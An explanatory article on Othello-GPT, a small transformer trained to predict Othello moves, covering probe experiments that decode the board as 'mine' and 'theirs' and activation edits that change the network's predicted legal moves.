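# Othello-GPT: a transformer's internal board and the difference between a world model and a planner

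## Othello, next-move prediction and the question asked in 2022

Othello-GPT is a small neural network that predicts the next move in a game of Othello from the moves already played. It has the same architecture as the GPT language models, but its vocabulary is squares on a board instead of words. Li, Hopkins and colleagues built it for *Emergent World Representations* (2022) to find out what a network learns when its only task is to continue sequences. They gave it no board and no rules, but they could decode the position of the discs from its activations (the numbers a network computes while processing an input). When they edited those numbers, the predicted moves changed to match.

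The result became a standard example of a *world model* that arises from prediction alone. In this literature, the term means an internal representation that the network uses and from which one can recover the hidden state behind the data. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, still describe the Othello experiments as the canonical evidence. Having a world model is different from being a planner, a system that chooses actions by evaluating their predicted consequences against an objective. In much of the later work on networks that play board games, the main question is whether an experiment has found a world model or a planner.

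### The game

Othello is a game for two players, Black and White, on a board of 8 by 8 squares. Columns are lettered A to H, and rows are numbered 1 to 8 from the top. Every disc is black on one side and white on the other. Under the World Othello Federation's *Official rules for the game Othello*, a player must place a disc so that a horizontal, vertical or diagonal line of opposing discs lies between it and another disc of the player's own colour. The player then flips all the opposing discs in every such line. A player who cannot flip any discs forfeits the turn. The game ends when neither player can move, and the player with more discs of their colour wins.

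Suppose that D4 and E5 start black and that D5 and E4 start white. Black opens at E3, trapping the white disc on E4 between E3 and E5, so E4 flips to black. White replies at D3, which traps the black disc on D4 between D3 and D5, and D4 flips to white. If Black now plays C4, the disc on D4 lies between black discs on C4 and E4 and flips back to black.

| Move | Disc flipped | Black discs afterwards | White discs afterwards |
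|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | D4, E5 | D5, E4 |
| Black E3 | E4 | D4, E3, E4, E5 | D5 |
| White D3 | D4 | E3, E4, E5 | D3, D4, D5 |
| Black C4 | D4 | C4, D4, E3, E4, E5 | D3, D5 |

(The Federation's own diagram has the four central colours the other way round, so its first moves are C4, D3, E6 and F5. The two boards are mirror images and the game is the same.)

The written record of this opening is just "E3, D3, C4". D4 isn't in the record, even though it has been black, then white, then black again. The record also doesn't show who made each move. Turns usually alternate, but a player sometimes forfeits one, and the list doesn't mark forfeits. It is easy to tell whether a square is occupied, because every occupied square is either one of the four central squares or in the list. Its colour depends on every later move that ran a line through it, and whether that line flipped anything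 depended on the colours of other squares at the time.

Chawla and colleagues define a game of this type by a starting board *B*₀, a rule *V* that gives the legal moves on any board, and an update rule *U* that gives the board after a move. If *m*ₖ is the *k*-th move, then *B*ₖ = *U*(*m*ₖ, *B*ₖ₋₁), and the legal continuations are *V*(*B*ₖ). The obvious way to find the legal moves after move 40 is to apply *U* forty times and then *V*. Othello-GPT receives only the moves *m*₁, *m*₂ and so on, not *B*, *V* or *U*.

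### From a list of moves to a prediction

The network is a *transformer*, the design behind nearly all current language models. A transformer works on tokens, the units of its vocabulary. Othello-GPT has 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc (the four central squares start full). It turns each token in the list into a vector of 512 numbers, which also carries information about the token's place in the list. These vectors pass through a stack of layers.

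Each layer has two parts, attention and a small feed-forward network. At every position in the list, attention computes how much weight to give that position and each earlier one, then brings in a weighted mixture of information from them. Later positions are masked, so a prediction cannot draw on future moves. Each layer of Othello-GPT has eight of these attention mechanisms, called heads, side by side. The feed-forward network processes each position separately. Both parts add their output to the vector already at each position, and this running vector, which every layer reads and adds to, is called the *residual stream*. The Bau Lab, an interpretability research group, credits the idea to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). After the last layer, a linear map converts the vector at the final position into 60 scores, which are then turned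 into 60 probabilities, one for each possible next move.

Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the move that came next. If the games consist of random legal moves, the best prediction gives every legal move the same probability and every other move zero. After E3 and D3, for instance, Black can play C2, C3, C4, C5 or C6. The ideal network gives each move a probability of one fifth, so its average loss on that position is log 5, which skill at Othello would not lower.

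Othello-GPT has eight layers, and a longer list of moves makes its computation wider but not deeper. Within one forward pass (one run of the network from input to output), a vector in a given layer depends only on vectors in the layer below, so information can travel at most as many steps as there are layers, as He, Fan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Ceiling of a Task*. Language models can get around this limit by writing out intermediate steps and reading them back as input. Othello-GPT cannot do this because it can only output moves.

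It is less clear how much this limits the network. According to the survey *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (2026), constant depth sharply limits what transformers can do on deeply sequential tasks. He and colleagues found a clear example when they trained small transformers, most of them with four layers, to multiply out a list of elements of a finite group. The task resembles board tracking because every item updates a running state. Without written intermediate steps, accuracy stayed high up to a certain list length and then collapsed, and adding layers increased that length. However, many algorithmic problems have direct parallel solutions and don't need a long series of steps, as *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) points out. The impossibility theorems also concern lists that grow without limit, while an Othello game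 lasts at most 60 moves. The depth limit therefore doesn't settle whether the network can compute the board, but it makes it very unlikely that the network replays a long game one move at a time. Any look-ahead, meaning the use of internally represented future moves to choose the present one, would have to fit into the same eight layers.

### Training and illegal moves

Li and colleagues started the model from random weights, including the vectors for the 60 tokens, so nothing initially marked two squares as neighbours. They contrast this with AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which had the board and the rules built in and was designed to win.

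The researchers trained separate copies of the network on two kinds of data. The *championship model* was trained on games between human players from two online archives, 7,605 from one and 132,921 from the other. The researchers used four fifths of these games for training and held back the rest for testing (validation). The *synthetic model* was trained on 20 million computer-generated games in which both sides made random legal moves, with about 3.8 million more for validation.

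To test the networks, Li and colleagues checked whether the move each network rated most probable was legal at every step of the validation games. An untrained network's top prediction was illegal 93.29% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the championship model and 0.01% for the synthetic model.

The championship model had a higher error rate than the synthetic model, but it also trained on far fewer games, about 112,000 compared with 20 million, so the two error rates can't show whether strategic play is harder to learn from. The ability is not limited to one network. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models, including T5, Mistral and LLaMA-2, to predict the next move from the previous ones, and concluded that these models learn to play Othello.

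Checking only that the network's first choice is legal is also a fairly lenient test, since a network could pass by finding one legal move in each position. Chawla and colleagues scored all the probabilities the network assigned, using the measure α = 1 − *D*(*P*‖*Q*) / *D*(*P*‖*R*). *P* is the ideal prediction, *Q* is the network's prediction and *R* gives equal probability to every move on the board, legal or not. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the second distribution departs from the first. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than giving every move equal probability. Their network, with the same eight layers, eight heads and width of 512, scored 0.995 on ordinary Othello. It had learned close to the full set of legal moves in each position, with about the right probability on each.

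The number of possible games is evidence against memorisation as the explanation for such figures. The Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences entry *Number of possible Reversi games at the end of the n-th ply* gives 24,571,056 possible move lists after ten moves, more than the 20 million training games. After twelve moves there are about 1.9 billion, and the training games can cover at most about 1% of them.

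Li and colleagues also tested directly whether the network was relying on stored move lists. They generated a new training set of 20 million games that left out one of Black's four possible first moves, which excluded a quarter of all possible games. The network trained on this set still had an error rate of only 0.02% on games it had never encountered, which memorization cannot explain.

The network could still pass this test by remembering boards instead of move lists. Different move orders often lead to the same board. Brobecker's *Number of different Othello positions at the end of the n-th ply* (2006) lists 11,922,442 distinct boards after ten moves, fewer than half the number of move lists. A game with the missing opening can therefore arrive at a board that the training games reached by another route. Li and colleagues accept this and reply that memory for boards would support their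 hypothesis. The reply seems right, since a network that treats two different move lists alike because they produce the same board must already have computed something about the board. The test also does not rule out that the network might rely on a large collection of local rules about which moves tend to become legal after which others. Such rules could carry over to a new opening without any representation of the position as a whole.

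Chess research had reached the same point a year earlier. In *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021) trained a 12-layer transformer on 200,000 chess games. Their notation gave each move as a starting square followed by an ending square, so they could prompt the network with a starting square and check whether it predicted a legal ending square. They did this after 51 to 100 moves of games that were not in the training data. The prediction was legal 97.7% of the time for the piece that the player actually moved next, and 91.9% of the time for other pieces that could legally have moved. They attributed the drop to the training data, since people seldom make legal but pointless moves. The network also depended on the early part of the game. When it was trained on 50,000 games, limiting attention to the previous 50 tokens reduced accuracy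 from 92.9% to 86.0%. These results fit a network that keeps track of the pieces, but the evidence came entirely from prompts and outputs. Li and colleagues built on the chess study and chose a simpler game so that they could examine the activations.

### Two questions about predictors

The first question was whether a system trained to predict the next word learns anything beyond *surface statistics*, which Li and colleagues describe as a long list of correlations that do not reflect a causal model of the process behind the text. They trace the sceptical view to the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, who argued in 2020 that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning, and to a 2021 paper by Bender and others on the dangers of "stochastic parrots". The question matters in practice because correlations that hold in the training data may fail on unfamiliar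 inputs. Li's 2023 essay in The Gradient, *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?*, illustrates the dispute with a story about a crow outside a window. The crow hears two friends call out their Othello moves but never sees the board, and one day it begins to call out legal moves of its own. Nobody can tell from its calls alone whether it has picked up patterns in the sounds or is following the game.

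The second question was whether a predictor could contain an agent. People write and play with aims in mind, and a network that predicts them well has to predict their choices. It could learn which moves strong players tend to make in which positions. It could also, in principle, do internally what the players do, considering several moves, working out where each one leads and picking the best by some standard. Such a network would be a planner even though its developers had trained it only to predict, and its standard might not be one they had chosen or would approve of. Li's crow shows that the two questions are separate, since the bird may follow the game perfectly and still have no notion of a good move or of winning. The synthetic model's training games contained no strategy to learn, because nobody in them was trying to win. The championship model did learn from players who were, but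 its training rewarded accurate prediction of the loser's moves as much as the winner's.

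## Reading the board from the network's activations

To look for the board inside Othello-GPT, Li and colleagues trained *probes*. A probe is a small classifier that predicts a chosen fact from a network's activations, in this case the state of a square. If the probe is accurate on examples outside its training data, the fact is *decodable* from the activations. Decodability depends on what information the activations hold and how easily a classifier can extract it. A network can hold information that doesn't affect its output, so testing whether Othello-GPT uses the board requires a separate experiment.

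### How a probe works

Suppose a game has reached move 20. The researchers run the trained network on the 20 moves, with its weights fixed, and record the 512 numbers at the last position after one of the layers. An ordinary Othello program replays the same moves and labels each square as empty, black or white. Repeating this for many positions gives a large set of activation vectors paired with correct labels. Li and colleagues trained their probes on a random 80% of the pairs and used the other 20% to measure the error rate, the share of squares a probe gets wrong.

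A *linear probe* classifies one square as empty, black or white by computing softmax(*Wx*), where *x* is the activation vector and *W* has a row of 512 weights for each state. Each row gives a weighted sum of the activations, softmax turns the three sums into probabilities, and the probe outputs the most probable state. Each row is also a direction in the 512-dimensional activation space, and the weighted sum measures how far the activation vector extends in that direction. Reading all 64 squares takes 192 directions, three per square.

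A *nonlinear probe* adds a hidden layer and computes softmax(*W*₁ ReLU(*W*₂*x*)), where *W*₂ produces intermediate sums and ReLU replaces the negative ones with zero. This lets the probe detect when exactly one of two things is true, which no single weighted sum can do.

Li and colleagues trained both kinds of probe on every layer of the synthetic model. For comparison, they also trained them on a copy of the network with random, untrained weights. The error rates, in per cent, were:

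| Layer | Linear probe, untrained network | Linear probe, synthetic model | Nonlinear probe, untrained network | Nonlinear probe, synthetic model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.7 | 21.9 | 25.5 | 11.3 |
| 2 | 27.1 | 20.5 | 25.4 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 27.6 | 20.4 | 25.5 | 4.8 |
| 4 | 28.0 | 20.6 | 25.8 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 28.3 | 21.1 | 26.0 | 2.4 |
| 6 | 28.5 | 21.6 | 26.2 | 1.8 |
| 7 | 28.7 | 22.2 | 26.2 | 1.7 |
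| 8 | 28.9 | 23.1 | 26.4 | 4.6 |

The best linear probe got 20.4% of squares wrong, or about 13 per board. The best nonlinear probe, at layer 7, got 1.7% wrong, or about one per board. The standard deviations over 100 random seeds were at most 0.1 percentage points, so chance variation between training runs can't explain the gap. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board, but not in a simple linear form.

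The untrained network is the right baseline for these figures, and Li and colleagues call its comparison with the trained network the key one. A probe that always answers "empty" would be a simpler baseline, but the paper gives two different error rates for it, 52.95% and 47%. The first looks correct, because the board starts with four discs and gains one per move, so on average about 53% of squares are occupied over moves 1 to 59.

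A probe on an untrained network gets almost three quarters of the squares right because random weights scramble the move list without destroying it, and a weighted sum of the input is enough to tell which squares are occupied. Belinkov (2021) points out in *Probing Classifiers* that random features also contain a good deal of decodable information about language. The linear probe's result is unimpressive against this baseline, since training the network improved it by only five to eight points in most layers. But training reduced the nonlinear probe's error at layer 7 from 26.2% to 1.7%.

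### Whether the probe does the work

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* (2025), recalls being unconvinced by the nonlinear result. Othello-GPT was trained only to predict moves, but the probe was trained directly to predict the board. The activations might just be a compressed copy of the move list, and a powerful enough probe could then recover the moves and work out the board itself. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* (March 2023), had described the extreme case, a "probe" so large that it extracts the moves and computes the board from scratch.

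Li and colleagues found that their nonlinear probes were more accurate with more hidden units. They took this to mean that a larger probe captures more of what the activations contain, but accuracy could also have risen because a larger probe can do more of the computation.

Researchers who probe language models have a standard check for this problem, proposed in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019). They also train the probe on a control task with random labels, such as an arbitrary part of speech for each word, which it can get right only by memorising them. The probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A probe that does well on both has low selectivity, and its success on the real task is weak evidence about the network.

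Li and colleagues' untrained network serves a similar purpose. If the nonlinear probe could compute the board from any scrambled copy of the moves, it should have succeeded on the untrained network too. But the probe's hidden layer reduced the error at layer 7 only from 28.7% to 26.2% on that network, compared with a reduction from 22.2% to 1.7% on the synthetic model. The nonlinear probe's error on the synthetic model also fell steadily from layer 1 to layer 7, as expected if the network worked out the board in stages. Nanda regarded both facts as signs that the probe had found something real.

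A weaker form of the objection remains. Training could have led the network to store the moves in a tidier form without computing any flips, and the nonlinear probe could then have computed the flips itself. The probe might fail on an untrained network because random activations are hard to learn from. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) provides some evidence for this, reporting that accuracy on a control task, which is supposed to depend on the probe alone, dropped substantially when a random model replaced the trained language model. What a probe can learn therefore depends partly on how a network arranges its information, so the untrained baseline does not isolate the probe's own ability.

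Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained classifiers on a record of the moves that included whether anyone had played on a square, which player did so and how long ago, but left out all flips. They classified squares as black, white or empty with 80% accuracy, compared with 46% for always choosing the most common answer. On occupied squares alone, their accuracy was 64%. Garg's linear probe on Othello-GPT's activations reached 74%, less than the record without flips. Adding the activations to the record didn't improve a linear classifier, which scored 76.8% from the record alone and 76.7% from both. The linear black/white probe therefore gives no evidence that the network had computed any flips.

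Garg's nonlinear probe reached 89%. To express this as a share of the distance between the record and a perfect score, Garg used

*U* = (*A* − *F*) / (1 − *F*),

where *A* is the probe's accuracy and *F* is the accuracy available without flips. With *A* = 0.89 and *F* = 0.80, *U* is about 0.45. This understates what a nonlinear probe can do, because Garg trained on only about 4,700 positions per square. Li and colleagues' best accuracy of 98.3% would give a value of about 0.9, although their test positions were different. Something had clearly computed most of the flips, but a nonlinear probe with access to the whole record might have done part of that computation itself.

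### Mine and theirs

Nanda suspected that the network stored something simpler than colour, and that the nonlinear probe computed the colours from it. The first clue was a single neuron in layer 5. It seemed to respond when D1 was white and E2 was black on odd-numbered moves, and when D1 was black and E2 was white on even-numbered moves. The colours swapped with each turn, but whether each disc belonged to the player about to move stayed the same. Nanda then found that the network's activations encode whether a disc belongs to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("theirs").

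The opening E3, D3 shows the difference between labelling a disc by colour and labelling it "mine" or "theirs" relative to the player about to move. Black's first move, E3, flips the disc on E4 to black. White moves next, so that disc is "theirs". White's reply at D3 leaves E4 black, but Black is now about to move, so the disc becomes "mine". The disc on D4 changes from black to white when White plays D3, but it is "theirs" after both moves because each time it belongs to the player who has just moved.

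(Mitchell's essay defines "mine" by the player who has just moved, which swaps the two labels everywhere. The swap makes no difference to whether a linear probe can read them.)

Labelling discs as "mine" and "theirs" suits the task because the rules of Othello treat the players alike. If every disc on a board changed colour, White's legal moves would become Black's. A network that uses these labels can therefore apply one set of rules to both players. If it represented discs as black and white, it would need two sets or a way of converting between them.

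The encoding also explains why the linear probes failed. Let *t* be +1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is. Let *o* be +1 for a disc that is "mine" and −1 for one that is "theirs". If +1 stands for black and −1 for white, the colour of the disc is the product *o* × *t*. The first two positions of the example already contain all four combinations:

| Disc | About to move | Turn *t* | Ownership *o* | Colour *o* × *t* |
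|---|---|---|---|---|
| E4 after E3 | White | −1 | −1 (theirs) | +1 (black) |
| D5 after E3 | White | −1 | +1 (mine) | −1 (white) |
| E4 after D3 | Black | +1 | +1 (mine) | +1 (black) |
| D4 after D3 | Black | +1 | −1 (theirs) | −1 (white) |

Suppose some weighted sum *ao* + *bt* + *d* is positive for black discs and negative for white ones. The two black rows require −*a* − *b* + *d* > 0 and *a* + *b* + *d* > 0, which add to 2*d* > 0. The two white rows require *a* − *b* + *d* < 0 and −*a* + *b* + *d* < 0, which add to 2*d* < 0. Since *d* can't be both positive and negative, no choice of weights separates black discs from white ones.

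With a hidden layer, a probe can compute the product of *o* and *t* using only two hidden units for each square. The expression ReLU(*o* + *t*) + ReLU(−*o* − *t*) − 1 equals +1 when *o* and *t* agree and −1 when they differ. Nanda conjectured that Li and colleagues' nonlinear probe had learned to do this, extracting "whose turn is it?" and "is this disc mine?" and combining the answers. Nanda called this speculation, and the arithmetic shows only that such a probe could easily have done it.

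To test the encoding, Nanda trained one linear probe on positions with Black to move and another on positions with White to move. Within each group, a disc's colour determines whether it belongs to the player to move, and both probes were close to perfect. Their directions were nearly the negatives of each other, so a direction that indicated black on one turn indicated white on the next. A single black/white probe trained on both groups therefore had to fit two contradictory patterns. Nanda left out the first and last five moves of each game, which made the task somewhat easier than Li and colleagues' version.

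Because the move list doesn't mark forfeited turns, counting moves doesn't always show whose turn it is. Garg found that the network's top prediction was legal 98.67% of the time after a forfeit, compared with 99.94% over all positions. A network that relied only on whether the move count was odd or even would often predict moves for the wrong player after a forfeit.

According to Nanda, Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, had predicted that the nonlinear probe was doing some computation on top of a linear representation, while Martin Wattenberg, one of Li's co-authors, had expected the representation itself to be nonlinear. Wattenberg then joined Nanda and Andrew Lee for a fuller study.

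### Accuracy and depth

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, trained a linear probe for each layer of the synthetic model with the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty". They tested it on 1,000 separate games. Accuracy rose from 90.9% at the first layer to 99.6% at the seventh and was 99.5% at the last. At 99.5%, a probe makes about one mistake in every three boards. A linear probe for black and white stayed at about 75% in all but the first layer, where it was lower. The nonlinear black/white probe reached 98.7%, below the 99.6% that the linear probe reached with "mine" and "yours". Always guessing the most common state of each square at each point in the game gives 61.8%.

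The linear probe's success is much stronger evidence that the network computes the board. A weighted sum of a plain list of moves can't work out which discs have flipped, so a linear probe can succeed only if the network has already worked that out. The new labels give the probe some help, since the researchers need to know whose turn it is to write them. But that is one fact per position, shared by all 64 squares, and it doesn't reveal which discs have flipped.

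Garg's comparison confirms that the relabelling did not make the problem easy. The record without flips gave 81% accuracy on "mine", "theirs" and "empty", almost the same as on the colours. The linear probe on the activations reached 98.6%, which closed 92% of the remaining gap to a perfect score. This time, adding the activations to the record raised a linear classifier's accuracy from 80.8% to 98.9%. Mitchell also changed position after seeing the linear result, and reports trying with collaborators to disprove it and failing.

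*Excess Separability* (2026), a paper on detecting test questions in models' training data, notes that a failed linear probe shows only that the property isn't linearly decodable at the place the researchers looked. Li and colleagues' linear probes failed because they tested for colour rather than ownership, even though the two describe the same board once the turn is known. Nanda and colleagues call this the danger of "projecting our preconceptions". They imagine a model of physics with a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. Someone looking for the distance would call this representation nonlinear, while someone calculating gravity, which depends on the square, would call it linear.

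Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, repeated the measurement on an eight-layer network they had trained themselves. The results from their mine/yours probes were within about 0.1 percentage points of Nanda and colleagues' at every layer, and their black/white probes again stayed near 75%. The encoding is therefore not specific to one set of trained weights.

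They also trained smaller networks, with one to eight layers and either one or eight attention heads. The smallest, with one layer and one head, predicted legal moves about 95% of the time. A linear probe could recover much of the board from a one-layer network, and its accuracy at the first layer was similar in networks with one, four and eight layers. In the eight-layer network, first-layer accuracy was 90.8%, or about six wrong squares per board, well above the 81% that Garg obtained without flips. Accuracy reached 99.1% by layer 5, and the last three layers added little.

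This pattern fits the limit on depth. Othello-GPT has a rough version of the whole current board almost at once and corrects it over the next few layers, rather than replaying the game move by move. However, a very shallow network may contain board information without relying on it, and Hazineh and colleagues' tests indicated that this was true of their one-layer networks.

Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) later found, in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, that the 192 directions are not independent of one another. Their probe has one vector **r** for each square and one vector **f** for each of the three states, and all squares share the same three state vectors. It maps the activations linearly to a matrix **B**, then scores a state on a square as **r**ᵀ**Bf**. Despite this constraint, the probe reached 99% accuracy with 56,582 parameters,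 compared with 98,304 for the ordinary linear probe. Two dimensions were enough for the state vectors, and these roughly separated empty from occupied and "mine" from "theirs".

The vectors for the squares also formed a surface on which the rows and columns of the board were visible. This is weaker evidence than the accuracy, because Li and colleagues had seen a jumbled version of the board's grid in the weights of probes trained on an untrained network. The shared state vectors are stronger evidence than the surface. They suggest that the network represents "mine" in a related way across the board, even though a linear probe would have worked equally well with 64 unrelated codes, one for each square.

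### Comparing models without a probe

Every probe requires someone to choose the labels. Yuan and Søgaard avoided this by comparing networks with each other. Their seven language models, when trained on the full synthetic data, had next-move error rates below 0.1%. If models with different designs learn the same board, their internal features should be arranged similarly, and a suitable mapping should carry one model's features onto another's. Yuan and Søgaard aligned the features in this way and measured the match by cosine similarity, which is 100% when two vectors point in the same direction and zero when they are at right angles. The similarities ranged from 69% to 97%, which they took as evidence that the models had learned the layout of the board.

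The models in the alignment test predicted illegal moves much more often than the headline error rate suggests. They had trained on only 20,000 games, and between 24% and 38% of their predicted moves on synthetic games were illegal. Any features they shared were not enough for them to follow the rules reliably. The abstract gives a similarity of 99%, but that figure isn't among the reported similarities.

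The comparison also lacks an untrained baseline, and it compares models with each other rather than with the true board. Two networks given the same move lists could develop similar features because both record which squares are occupied, or which moves tend to follow which, even if neither computes any flips. The alignment shows that different models organise Othello moves in similar ways, but the linear probes remain better evidence that a model represents the board, because their predictions for each square can be checked against its true state.

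## Changing the board inside the network

Researchers test whether Othello-GPT's predictions depend on the board encoded in its activations by editing those activations partway through a run to encode a different board. The input move list stays the same. If the predicted moves become legal for the new board, the network must be using the part of the activations that was edited.

### How the edit works

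In the earlier position after E3 and D3, White has discs on D3, D4 and D5, and Black can play C2, C3, C4, C5 or C6. If the disc on D4 were black, C4 would become illegal because it relied on trapping that disc. D2 and D6 would become legal because Black could trap the white discs on D3 and D5 against the black disc on D4. If the network uses its encoded board, flipping D4 on that board should make the network drop C4 from its predicted moves and add D2 and D6.

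Li and colleagues made such edits with their nonlinear probe. Training a probe adjusts its weights while the activations stay fixed. The edit keeps the probe fixed and adjusts the activation vector *x* instead:

*x*′ ← *x* − *α* ∂*L*(*p*(*x*), *B*′) / ∂*x*

Here *p*(*x*) is the probe's output, *B*′ is the board the researchers want, and *α* is the step size. *L* is the cross-entropy loss, which grows as the probe's output departs from *B*′. The derivative gives the effect on the loss of a small change in each of the 512 numbers, so each step moves the vector towards one that the probe would classify as *B*′. A full test goes as follows:

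1. The network processes the move list as usual up to a chosen starting layer.
2. The researchers pick a square and define *B*′ as the current board with the disc on that square flipped.
3. They apply gradient steps to the vector at the last position in the list, so that the probe for that layer outputs *B*′.
4. The network computes the next layer from the edited vector. The researchers edit the result in the same way, and continue to the last layer.
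5. They compare the network's most probable moves with the legal moves on *B*′.

Step 4 is necessary because the edit changes only a small part of what the network has computed. After 20 moves, the eight layers hold 160 vectors, one per layer and position, and an edit to one vector directly changes only that one. Attention in the next layer then brings information from the 19 earlier positions into the last one. In one example, Li and colleagues flipped the disc on C4 after the fifth layer, and the probe on the sixth layer detected the original colour again. When they repeated the edit there and in later layers, the flip persisted.

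The edit's effect also depends on the layer where it starts. The earliest layers do not yet represent the board reliably, so there is little to edit. Starting in the last layers changes the probe's output, but too few layers remain to compute the new legal moves. Li and colleagues got the best results by starting at layer 4 and editing five layers.

A single vector encodes all 64 squares, so an edit to one disc could also disturb others. Li and colleagues added a penalty for changes to the probe's output on the other 63 squares, but it didn't clearly reduce the errors.

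### Reachable and unreachable boards

Li and colleagues tested 1,000 boards that legal play can reach and 1,000 that it can't. For a board with *N* legal moves, they took the network's *N* most probable moves and counted the errors, meaning illegal moves in this set plus legal moves missing from it. As a baseline, they scored the unedited network's predictions against the edited board.

| Test boards | Average errors without the edit | Average errors with the edit |
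|---|---|---|
| 1,000 reachable | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| 1,000 unreachable | 2.59 | 0.06 |

Both sets contain *N* moves, so every illegal move in the network's set takes the place of a legal one, and errors come in pairs. An average of 0.12 errors therefore means that the network made none on at least 94% of the reachable boards and, by the same calculation, on at least 97% of the unreachable ones.

Unreachable boards are the harder test because no game leads to them, so the network can't have learned what usually follows. If an edit produces a reachable board, the activations might resemble those the network computes for some other game. The network could then predict what usually follows in such games without applying any rule to the board. Li's essay in The Gradient gives the example of a board with two disconnected blocks of discs, which can't occur because every new disc touches an existing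 one. The edit to D4 above also produces an unreachable board, because it leaves White with two discs and White always has at least three after its first move.

The division between the two sets may be less clean than it looks. Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, reused Li and colleagues' method of generating edits, which flips a disc in a real game without checking whether any game could reach the result. They then searched exhaustively for such games. Of the 996 edited boards for which they could determine reachability, 555 were unreachable. This does little to weaken the original conclusion, because their edits worked about equally well on reachable and unreachable boards.

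Counting errors among the top *N* moves also tests only how the network ranks moves, not the probabilities it assigns them. Brodjian and colleagues compared the full set of predictions with the ideal ones for the edited board. Their edits removed between 62% and 72% of the unedited network's error, so the edited network ranks the right moves highest but doesn't give them exactly the right probabilities.

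### Editing along one direction

Nanda was impressed by these results but wary of the method. Gradient descent is powerful enough to push activations far from anything the network normally computes, and an edit could then succeed for the wrong reasons. If the network stores each disc as "mine" or "theirs" along a direction, a much simpler edit should work. Let *v* be a vector of length 1 that points along the mine/theirs direction for one square. The coordinate of *x* along *v* is *x*·*v*, and Nanda replaced it with −*k* times its value:

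*x*′ = *x* − (1 + *k*)(*x*·*v*)*v*

With *k* = 1, the edit reverses the sign of this coordinate and leaves everything at right angles to it unchanged. Nanda applied it once, after the fifth layer, and it worked on the first attempt.

Nanda called this the weakest part of the investigation because it rested on a handful of cases. The results depended on the value of *k*, which Nanda varied between 0 and 16. One edit worked only when Nanda applied it at the previous layer. Flipping two discs at once had a weaker and less reliable effect than flipping one. Newly legal moves tended to receive less probability than moves that had been legal all along. On an unedited board, legal moves had a log probability of about −2 and illegal moves about −11. Nanda argued that raising a move from −11 to −4 would still be a large effect. As a probability, that is a rise from about 1 in 60,000 to 1 in 55, compared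 with about 1 in 7 for the other legal moves.

Li and colleagues trained the network with dropout, which may be part of the problem. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training, which tends to make the network store the same information in several places. An edit to one copy then leaves the others intact.

Nanda and colleagues turned the idea into a systematic test on 1,000 cases. They added a fixed vector to the residual stream at every layer:

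*x*′ = *x* + *α v*<sub>*d*</sub>

The vector *v*<sub>*d*</sub> is the linear probe's direction for the chosen square and state *d* ("mine", "yours" or "empty"), and *α* sets the size of the edit. Flipping a disc this way left an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 0.12 for the gradient method and 2.72 with no edit.

Adding the "empty" direction to erase discs left 0.02 errors, compared with 0.11 for the gradient method and 2.73 with no edit. Erasing is a severe test because the emptied square can become a legal move, even though no game in the training data contains the same move twice.

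The probes had also found a direction for discs that the latest move had flipped. Subtracting this direction for one such disc reduced the errors from 1.69 to 0.49, so the network's predictions also depend on that information, though this edit was less precise.

### Where in the network edits work

Nanda and colleagues had to edit several layers before the predictions changed. They suggested that later layers may still use information from earlier layers, or that the network may repair its own computation after an edit. But Hazineh and colleagues found that editing a single layer can work, depending on the layer. They gave their network a list of moves, edited one layer to encode the board that would have resulted from a different legal last move, and compared the network's scores with the scores it gave after that other move. Across 50 games, the edit worked best in the middle layers and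 early in the game. It had no effect in the last two layers, even though a linear probe can still read the board there.

The same test failed on one-layer networks, which also contain a partly decodable board. A network with four layers and one attention head behaved much like the full-sized one. Some depth seems necessary because one layer has to build the board and another has to use it.

Brodjian and colleagues' results explain why edits fail in late layers. Their single-layer edits succeeded after the fourth and fifth layers but failed from the sixth onwards. They then stopped each position from attending to any other in the later layers. Blocking attention in the last two layers raised the prediction loss by only 0.013, from about 2.03, while blocking it from the fifth layer onwards raised it by at least 0.258. So by about the fifth layer, the network has gathered most of what it needs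 from the move list, and the later layers turn that into legal moves. Editing the board after that point fails, even though the board is still readable, because the network has already used it.

The evidence for late positions is mixed. Hazineh and colleagues found that their edits had less effect in these positions and suggested that the network may rely on surface statistics once few empty squares remain. Nanda and colleagues tested 1,000 positions after move 30 and still reduced the errors from 1.99 to 0.11, but they edited every layer. The network seems to use the board late in the game too, perhaps alongside simpler methods that an edit to one layer doesn't override.

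### Latent saliency maps

Edits can also show which squares a particular prediction depends on. To explain why the network predicts a certain move, Li and colleagues flip each disc on the encoded board in turn and record how the probability of that move changes. The score for square *s* is

*S*<sub>*s*</sub> = *p*₀ − *p*<sub>*s*</sub>

where *p*₀ is the move's probability before any edit and *p*<sub>*s*</sub> is its probability after flipping the disc on *s*. Colouring the board by these scores gives a *latent saliency map*. An ordinary saliency map assigns importance to parts of the input, which here would be moves in the list. This one assigns it to squares on a board that the network never receives.

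In the position after E3 and D3, a perfect predictor gives C4 a probability of 1/5. Flipping D4 makes C4 illegal, so D4 scores 0.2 for that move. D4 scores only about 0.03 for C3, which stays legal through the line from D3 to E3. The flipped board has one more legal move, so C3's probability falls only from 1/5 to 1/6.

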